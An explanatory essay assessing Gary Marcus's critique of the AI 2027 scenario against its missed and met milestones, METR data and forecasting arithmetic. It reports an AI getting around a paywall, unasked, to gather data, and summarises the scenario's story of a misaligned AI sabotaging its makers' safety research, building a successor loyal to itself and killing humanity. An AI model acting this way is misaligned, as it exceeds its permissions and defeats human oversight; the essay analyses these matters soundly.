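# Gary Marcus's case that missed milestones discredit the AI 2027 scenario

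## What AI 2027 predicted, and how firmly

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it on 3 April 2025. The story runs from the clumsy AI assistants of that year to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, called it fiction in May 2025 and declared it "officially postponed" that November, after its lead author said progress was running slower than the scenario. Marcus counts the missed dates against the whole forecast. The authors reply that they were never confident of 2027, though they moved their forecasts later over the rest of 2025.

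Five people signed the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. Much of the team's credibility came from Kokotajlo's August 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which foresaw $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander admitted that the post had the controls arriving in mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, and that it predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never happened. According to a commenter on a critique by the blogger titotal, Marcus had received the full draft of AI 2027 with its background research.

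### The chain of dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2025, companies advertise agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. These agents are unreliable and few people use them. Coding agents are already more useful and sometimes save a programmer days of work. The scenario predicts that mid-2025 agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert scores about 70%, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

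Late in 2025 OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, and the loop that drives the rest of the story begins.

| Date in the scenario | Milestone | What it enables |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents that run errands and write code, unreliably | Some companies fit them into their work |
| Late 2025 | Agent-1, "great at helping with AI research" | By early 2026, algorithmic progress 50% faster than without AI |
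| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at research engineering | Algorithmic progress at three times the unaided pace |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | Four times the unaided pace, and ten times by June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | About fifty times the unaided pace |
| November 2027 | Agent-5, vastly better than the best human researchers | AI that plays company politics better than people do |
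| December 2027 | Superintelligence | An economy that AI plans and robots build, from 2028 |

The last two rows belong to the darker of two endings. (An appendix dates the superhuman AI researcher to August 2027, a month before the story introduces Agent-4.)

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in February 2027, so OpenBrain never leads by more than a few months. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. The safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their research, a whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and in mid-2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the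 committee votes 6–4 to stop, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read, and a few humans stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending first because they thought it more plausible.

### How each step brings on the next

Three of the seven milestones fall in the last four months of 2027 because of a feedback loop. AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner, and the better AI speeds up research further.

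AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with what it calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capability. AI 2027 estimates that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and that the other half comes from more computing power, which AI researchers cannot create. So when Agent-3 quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, the pace of overall progress only about doubles.

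AI 2027 dates each milestone after the superhuman coder by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that interval according to how much AI would help. Its forecast also links the timing of the superhuman coder to the pace of progress afterward. If full automation of coding comes late, it has taken more computing power and more ideas than expected, and the later steps will probably take more as well.

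A high multiplier speeds up progress only until research reaches physical limits. AI 2027 gives an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached physical limits after five to ten more years, the AIs would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

The usual objection to such loops is that research needs experiments, experiments need chips, and extra labour can't produce chips quickly. *AI 2027* accepts much of this. Its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed, but bottlenecks and diminishing returns mean that algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander answers that smarter researchers use the same chips more efficiently, and that algorithms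 have already supplied about half of AI's gains since 2020. That is decent evidence that ideas can substitute for hardware at the pace of human research, but much weaker evidence for a multiplier of fifty, which no one has observed in any field. To reach that multiplier, the scenario needs AI to acquire "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, and OpenBrain trains Agent-3 in it only after coding is fully automated. The later milestones in the table therefore can't happen on time unless the superhuman coder arrives in early 2027.

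### Why one story, and why 2027

In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland says the team saw that many people talked about AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked out, step by step, what it would look like. A concrete story gives critics something to disagree with and holds the attention of readers who would not finish an abstract argument. The drawback is that it includes details the team thought improbable. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs end up with. On the larger matters, such as the timeline, misalignment and the role of government, the team tried to write down what they thought most likely.

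Choosing the likeliest event at every step would have made the scenario misleading. Lifland imagines a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome would never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. He thinks the team should have included more surprises.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also wanted people to check their predictions. They wrote in their foreword that concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". Marcus is doing the kind of checking they wanted, whether or not his verdict is correct.

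The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when drafting began in early 2024. Lifland says Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require a system to detect its own mistakes and change its approach. Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. He also expected AI to max out nearly every benchmark he knew of by 2027.

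Firmer evidence for the date came in March 2025, when METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the time horizon of AI on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI completes at a given success rate. In a reply under the *AI 2027* post on the Alignment Forum, an author said the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR's graph came out. The trend therefore supports the date but was not the original reason for it, although work on the trend did shorten Lifland's own forecast.

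Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, used the trend to forecast when AI would fully automate coding. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecast dates then depend almost entirely on judgements about how long a horizon full automation requires and whether the doubling time stays constant.

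Nikola Jurkovic's central guess for the required horizon was a month and a half of working time, which is about ten doublings away. At a steady 4.5 months each, these take 45 months from March 2025 and end in December 2028. If instead each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 29 months,

which ends in August 2027. Lifland's central guess was ten years of work, about sixteen doublings. That gives 2031 at the steady pace and spring 2028 at the quickening one. (The full model also allows for cost, for unreleased models inside the companies and for AI speeding up the research, so its dates differ somewhat from these.)

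On the quickening curve, any number of doublings takes at most 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 whatever length of task coding automation requires. Lifland defends some such curve in principle. He argues that AI will one day beat the best human at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. He adds that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. If he is right, the curve must steepen at some point, but his argument doesn't establish when. The 10% reduction in each successive doubling time is a judgement, and Lifland names the shape of the curve and the required horizon as the method's two big limitations. In the supplement, he gave a 45% probability to a quickening trend, 45% to a steady one and 10% to a slowing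 one. Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10% respectively.

### The forecasts for a superhuman coder

The supplement's definition of a superhuman coder is demanding. An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish the coding tasks of AI research thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require the agents to choose which experiments to run.

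Besides extending the time-horizon trend, Lifland and Jurkovic built a "benchmarks and gaps" model. It starts from the date when AI outdoes nearly all human attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, which they projected for 2026 by extending a curve. It then adds time for whatever the benchmark leaves out, such as huge codebases, vague instructions with no ready-made tests, and cost. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates. The table gives the median year for each forecast and the range the forecaster thought 80% likely to contain the correct year.

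| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The bottom row gives the forecasters' estimates after they allowed for errors in the models and events outside them. None of its medians is as early as the scenario's March 2027. The forecasts differ largely because of the estimates for the gaps. At the 2024 pace of progress, Jurkovic's central estimates add up to about 33 months, Lifland's to 43 and FutureSearch's to 75. FutureSearch allowed 18 months for learning to work without outside feedback, while Jurkovic allowed three. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch set out the disagreement at launch,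 but his *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* praised the other forecasts as "excellently done". In December 2025, the authors disclosed that a programming error had shifted the model's median by about nine months.

### The most likely year and the middle year

All the model-based forecasts had 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder, even where the median was later. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance. The median is later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail, as forecasts of new technology usually do, because the technology cannot arrive in the past but may take decades. Here is an invented forecaster's view in early 2026.

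| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 12% | 33% |
| 2029 | 9% | 42% |
| 2030 | 7% | 49% |
| 2031 | 5% | 54% |
| 2032–2040 | 24%, under 3% a year | 78% |
| Later or never | 22% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2031. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while assigning a total probability of 79% to later years.

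In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work) was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Alexander said at the time that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that the team kept the earlier year because it was still his mode and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast. In his launch post for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo called the team "highly uncertain".

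These statements were public but easy to miss next to a title that named a year. The AI Futures Project has conceded that it did not report the medians very prominently. The foreword's plain explanation that 2027 was the mode and the medians were "somewhat longer" dates from 22 November 2025.

AI 2027 is more confident in some of its dates than in others. An appendix describes the forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For the period after AI-driven research takes over in 2027, AI 2027 says that progress from a competent AI research engineer to superintelligence could be up to five times slower or faster than the scenario shows. The agent and coding milestones of 2025 and 2026, which Marcus attacked first, fall in the period that AI 2027 calls more grounded.

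## Marcus's objections to the agent and coding milestones, and what happened

In May 2025, a month after AI 2027 came out, Marcus went through the story passage by passage in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He liked the story's aim of frightening people into acting on AI risk, but called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He found the supplement on coding thoughtful and accepted that it made a decent argument that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027. But he pointed out that the forecasters' own ranges extended past 2050, and that the story's ending also requires machines to acquire their own drives and turn on people.

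### Reliable research agents by the end of 2025

Marcus agreed that agents stumbled in mid-2025, as the scenario's first milestone predicted, and he doubted that any of his readers would trust one to act for them unsupervised. He called Agent-1, the model that is "great at helping with AI research" by late 2025, a long shot. OpenBrain would have about six months to fix errors that language models had made from the start, and the field had a poor record of keeping such promises. Enthusiasts had said in 2023 that hallucinations, or made-up falsehoods, would be gone within months. In 2012 they had promised driverless cars for everyone by 2017. Marcus argued that because the rest of the story builds on Agent-1, a delay there pushes back every later date.

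*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), the authors' assessment of their own forecasts, put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By mid-2026, the authors had raised the figure to about 75%.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | A path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
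| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |

AI 2027 predicted that the top SWE-bench score would rise 13 points from 72%, but the best model gained only 2.5. Respondents to an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, were also too optimistic. They expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%.

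The worst score, 17%, was for uplift to the whole research programme, or how much AI speeds up a company's work on algorithms. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this score was low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of uplift at the start. After AI 2027 came out, METR reported a trial of early-2025 coding tools. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. The tools in the trial are now long out of date, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how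 much AI speeds them up.

The team graded its own predictions, and the uplift score rests on its own estimates. Still, it reported a lower score than the 75% that a plain average of the 15 individual predictions would have given. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The team had more room to be generous when grading the descriptive predictions, most of which it judged to be on pace.

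According to the grading of Agent-1, AI was helping a good deal with coding and much less with other parts of AI research, and AI 2027 had never predicted an AI that was great at all of AI research. That is a fair reading of the scenario, but Marcus had specifically doubted that "reliable AI agents that truly advance AI research" would arrive by the end of 2025, and he was right.

### The time-horizon graph

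Marcus also thought the scenario leaned too heavily on METR's graph of time horizons, which he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They admired the 107 programming problems that METR had collected, one of which took human experts almost 24 hours. But they objected to the vertical axis, the time horizon, because the time a task takes a person depends on much besides how difficult it is for a machine. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes a person longer if the passage is longer. Marcus and Davis thought one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks averaging 30 seconds of human time, and another averaging 20 minutes, and have GPT-4 score 50% on both. They argued that nobody can use such an arbitrary scale to predict what AI will do next. They added that software might be a special case, since companies can easily produce training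 data for it.

Much of this has held up. Writing for METR in January 2026, one of the graph's main authors complained that people overstate the precision of the measurements, and corrected the common misreading that a time horizon is how long an AI can work alone. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* added that METR had taken its human completion times from a very small and biased sample of its peers.

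The graph predicted the next year better than Marcus and Davis expected, though. In April 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 1.7 hours at 50% success. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, according to the blog clawdbytes (2026), which also reported that Marcus had renewed his criticism. The horizon had doubled about every four months, slightly faster than the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed, but the comparison is rough because METR revised its set of tasks in between. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures, including METR's.

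Marcus is correct that no exponential has to continue. He likes the example of a baby who would weigh a trillion pounds if its early growth continued long enough. METR's curve didn't flatten in the year after he wrote, but by 2026 it had become hard to interpret. Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's set, which left METR without a firm upper limit for the model's ability. Some of the latest acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

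The model that Lifland and Jurkovic built on the trend also had problems. In June 2025 titotal argued that its accelerating curve almost determines the answer in advance. If AI's horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching Jurkovic's target of a month and a half would take about 36 more doublings. But the forecast date would move only from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The forecast therefore depends very little on the data, since a sixty-billion-fold change in its starting point barely affects it. titotal also noticed that a curve the team had shared publicly didn't match the model.

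Lifland stood by the idea of an accelerating trend, but the team accepted that the shared graph was wrong. The team has since built a new model, which still uses time horizons.

The grading has two figures because the original graph was faulty. The 80% time horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the team originally published. It had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's April 2025 model, among the runs that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. The second figure is the better test of the model, but readers in 2025 saw the published curve, and the prediction missed when measured against it. The AI Futures Project says its newer model would have given a result between the two.

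### From demonstration to daily use

Marcus expected systems like Agent-1 to spend years in a phase he called "just a demo, still being debugged". For coding agents this was wrong within months. By September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Agents that run errands caught on more slowly. AI 2027 had predicted that they would struggle to win users in 2025, and its authors judged in their grading that this was correct.

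Agents are also doing larger jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated the project's roughly 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. This was far more than a demo, although translating a program is a favourable case for an agent because the old version shows exactly how the new one should behave.

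By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the code contributed per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code means much less than eight times the research. Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, under standard economic assumptions and supposing that the new code is as good as the old (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with him.

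Marcus also predicted that the "boneheaded errors" of language models would plague agents too, and he was right. In May 2026, Anthropic reported a 76% success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, so about one attempt in four failed. In METR's figures from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. Some errors are failures of judgement. Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI incidents, reports that Claude got around a paywall in Georgia to collect vote counts for an internal statistics project at Anthropic, though nobody had asked it to.

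Marcus wrongly assumed that unreliable agents would go unused. Engineers at Anthropic direct the agent and review its output, and an agent that fails a quarter of the time can still save them a lot of work if they can spot the failures easily.

### How the later agents come about

Marcus objected most strongly that AI 2027 never explains where its better agents come from. Agent-2 learns continuously from training data that datacentres full of its copies "work day and night" to make. This would solve a long-standing problem in machine learning. Agent-3 arrives two months later through breakthroughs in "neuralese recurrence" and memory. Agent-4 makes "substantial algorithmic strides" that the story never describes. Marcus compared these advances to Star Trek's positronic brain.

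Marcus is too harsh on the scenario's vocabulary. He mocked "neuralese", which means letting a model pass its internal numerical states forward as it reasons, so that it doesn't have to put every thought into words. He also mocked "iterated distillation and amplification", which means using a lot of computing power to get better answers from a model, then training the model to produce such answers quickly, and repeating. Researchers had proposed both ideas before 2025. But Marcus was right that nobody had shown they would produce the gains the scenario requires on the dates it gives.

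The scenario's main mechanism, the feedback loop between AI and AI research, doesn't depend on any one of these techniques. For most of 2026, the public evidence on this loop was code counts and staff surveys. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had been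 rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) gives a full account of the results.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

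For overall progress to double, the research behind it has to speed up by more than that. If algorithms normally supply half of progress and computing power the other half, as AI 2027 assumes, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that algorithmic progress had sped up two to three times. She then estimated the speed-up in the researchers' labour. Research also needs chips for experiments, and if chips and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain, which is four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her rough estimate for late 2026 was a tenfold speed-up in labour.

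AI 2027 depicted algorithmic progress as 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, therefore judged that events were several months ahead of the scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) That judgment holds for METR's central estimate, but at the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, the same half-and-half calculation gives 1.6 for algorithms, which would put Anthropic behind the scenario.

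Outsiders can't settle which is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. One member of METR's team had also received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz says its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who also follows the question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

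Even with the redactions, this is good evidence that the loop Marcus dismissed as storytelling is under way at one leading company. His complaint about the particular breakthroughs still stands. The public version of the assessment doesn't break down the acceleration by stage of training, so outsiders can't tell whether anything like Agent-2's continuous learning or Agent-3's neuralese is contributing to it.

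### Training data that a computer can check

Marcus had a more specific doubt about the story's training data. A company can generate synthetic maths problems endlessly, because a program can write the problem and check the answer. Marcus accepted that this had already produced considerable gains in maths and coding, but he said nobody knows how to do the same for questions such as how a drone war between India and Pakistan would unfold, or what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. He added that developers of driverless cars had used synthetic data for about a decade without solving driving.

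Of Marcus's technical objections, this one has held up best. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself warned that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade, might not have sped up. There is some evidence against the objection. Anthropic's score on its least-specified coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in six months. A commenter on Transformer also cited a follow-up METR study of other kinds of task to argue that Marcus was probably wrong to expect the time-horizon trend to be limited to software.

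AI 2027 can withstand much of this objection because its loop requires an AI that can do AI research, not one that can forecast wars. A computer can check large parts of that research. In one recurring test, Anthropic has each new model speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026.

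Research taste, which the scenario also depends on, is much harder to check, because it may take weeks and a lot of computing power to find out whether an experiment was worth running. In October 2026, METR judged that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

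## Whether a slipped date refutes the scenario

In his May 2025 essay, Marcus drew two different conclusions from a missed milestone. If one of the scenario's long shots fails to arrive on time, he wrote, "the entire timeline is moved back". Three sentences later he wrote that if any single step doesn't happen, "the entire scenario falls apart". In the second statement he dropped the words "on time" and so no longer distinguished a late step from a missing one.

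A missed date counts directly against AI 2027's timetable. It counts against the scenario's account of how AI speeds up AI research only to the extent that the milestone would have arrived on time if the account were right. If a company fully automates coding in 2029, the dates would be about two years out, but the account could still be right. The account would be wrong if a company automated coding in March 2027, on schedule, and its research went no faster.

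Marcus never stated a formal test, so any account of what he would accept as a refutation is a reconstruction. His objection seems to have been mostly about timing. He thought the scenario underestimated the time left to prepare for AGI "by years if not decades", though he said he couldn't promise that AGI wouldn't arrive within ten years. But he also thought that some of the story, such as AI escaping human control completely, might never happen, and a late coding milestone is very little evidence about that.

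### The eight long shots

Marcus also argued that the scenario was close to impossible before any date had slipped. He said a serious analysis would have put a probability on each of its long shots, such as making agents reliable, inventing neuralese recurrence, particular political choices, and humans going down without a fight. He then supposed that there were eight of these, gave each a 1-in-20 chance, and for simplicity treated them as independent:

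0.05⁸ ≈ 0.000000000039,

or about 4 in 100 billion. He called the 5% figures generous, "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous", and concluded that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The sound point behind Marcus's case is that each added detail makes a story more vivid and less probable, and AI 2027 has many details. Marcus mentions the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a politically active woman called Linda and found that most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

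But the 5% is an assumption, and the result is extremely sensitive to it. Raising each figure to 50% multiplies the result by a hundred million, to about 0.4%.

The steps aren't independent either. A company whose agents do reliable research has far more labour to spend on memory or continuous learning, so success at one step makes the next more likely. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each of the eight steps has an 80% chance given all the steps before it, the chance of completing all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. That 80% is as invented as Marcus's 5%, so neither calculation can show how likely the scenario is.

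The larger problem is that Marcus calculated the chance of one detailed scenario, in which there is a bloodless coup and domesticated, human-like animals then replace us all, within a decade. On AXRP, Lifland agreed with his host that any real future will contain many unlikely concrete details, so a full enough description of any future would have a probability close to zero. AGI could arrive without neuralese, a Chinese theft or the coup. Its probability is the total for every scenario in which it arrives, and AI 2027 is only one of these. Marcus's figure could be exactly right for that scenario, and AGI in 2027 could still be likely or unlikely.

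### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still, and that his usual answer was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, complained publicly, and by Marcus's account he was angry at having been misled.

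Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo was "now with me" in thinking AGI would probably not come this decade. That is barely true, since Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 means roughly even odds of AGI by the end of the decade.

He then went much further, writing that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". The term ends in January 2029, more than three years after he wrote. A forecaster with a median of 2030 can easily give AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving before the term ends. Kokotajlo's statement was good evidence that AGI had become less likely within the term, but no evidence that it had always been impossible. Marcus has other reasons for doubting it, about what language models lack, but a change in someone else's median can't replace them.

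In January 2026, the AI Futures Project responded to newspapers that had reported the change, including the Guardian and the Washington Post. The newspapers had compared the old mode, 2027, with the new median. The AI Futures Project said Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and 2030 in November 2025.

AI 2027 made this distinction early. A comment under *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes a footnote on the scenario's front page, which said the story showed "something like our mode" and that the median was later. Alexander subtitled *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Marcus also encountered the later date in June 2025, when he debated Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on a two-hour podcast. The contents list of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward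 AGI* (2025) includes "The Case for Short Timelines (Median 2028)". In the debate, Marcus argued that AI still hadn't solved basic problems of cognition that he had described in a 2001 book.

Still, the complaint about the title is fair. Few busy officials read footnotes, and a team that calls its forecast "AI 2027" should expect people to take 2027 as the forecast. Marcus thought Washington had built its AI policy around the idea. If so, the mode was a poor basis for that policy, and the authors had given it prominence by putting it in the title.

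The reply about modes and medians also explains only part of the shift, because the medians moved as well. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to December 2030, so his expected wait grew from a little over three years to almost five. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035 over the same period, partly because the team had corrected errors in its model. The authors learned that they had been too optimistic about speed, and Marcus was right to point it out.

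Their dates haven't slipped indefinitely, though. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave even odds that humanity would pass a "point of no return" by 2030, and from then until January 2026 his medians stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. Elon Musk, by contrast, quietly moved his date from 2025 to 2027, according to Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

### How much later, and how much less likely

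The authors' grading of their 2025 predictions included a way to turn a slow pace into new dates. AI 2027 shows a takeoff, the run from full automation of coding to superintelligence, that fills the year 2027. It begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those intervals become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The table applies the same division to other speeds. In August 2026 the authors estimated that the real pace was between 70% and 90%.

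| Pace of progress | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 50% | October 2028 | October 2030 |

The AI Futures Project adjusted the 65% row for the slower growth it expected in training compute and in the number of human researchers, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

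Dividing by the pace can only produce a delay. Any pace above zero gives a date for superintelligence, even if the mechanism is wrong, because the method assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed. The method does include a check for this, which is to ask, before estimating the pace, whether things are "veering off in a different direction entirely". That question, which the pace can't answer, is closer to Marcus's real disagreement with AI 2027.

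A slip should also lower a reader's confidence that AGI is coming soon at all. How far depends on how likely the slip was anyway, which Bayes' rule makes exact. The numbers here are invented. A reader in April 2025 gives a 40% chance to short timelines, say AGI by 2030. The reader thinks AI will miss a certain ambitious milestone with probability 0.6 if timelines are short and 0.95 if they are long. AI misses it. The chance of short timelines is now

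(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.81 ≈ 30%.

A missed milestone should make the reader noticeably more sceptical, but it is far from a refutation. Meeting the milestone on time would have been much stronger evidence, because the probability of that was 0.4 if timelines are short and 0.05 if they are long. It would have raised the probability of short timelines from 40% to about 84%.

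The effect of a miss therefore depends on how confident the forecasters were in 2027. If the probability of a miss under short timelines had been 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same miss would have cut the 40% to about 7%. Marcus's reading of November 2025 requires a probability near 0.1, but the forecasters' published medians support one closer to 0.6. Repeating the calculation for every missed prediction of 2025 would exaggerate the damage, because several of the misses probably shared one cause, slower progress than expected.

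### The forecasts move back toward 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland had pushed their forecasts later, but in April 2026 they moved them earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

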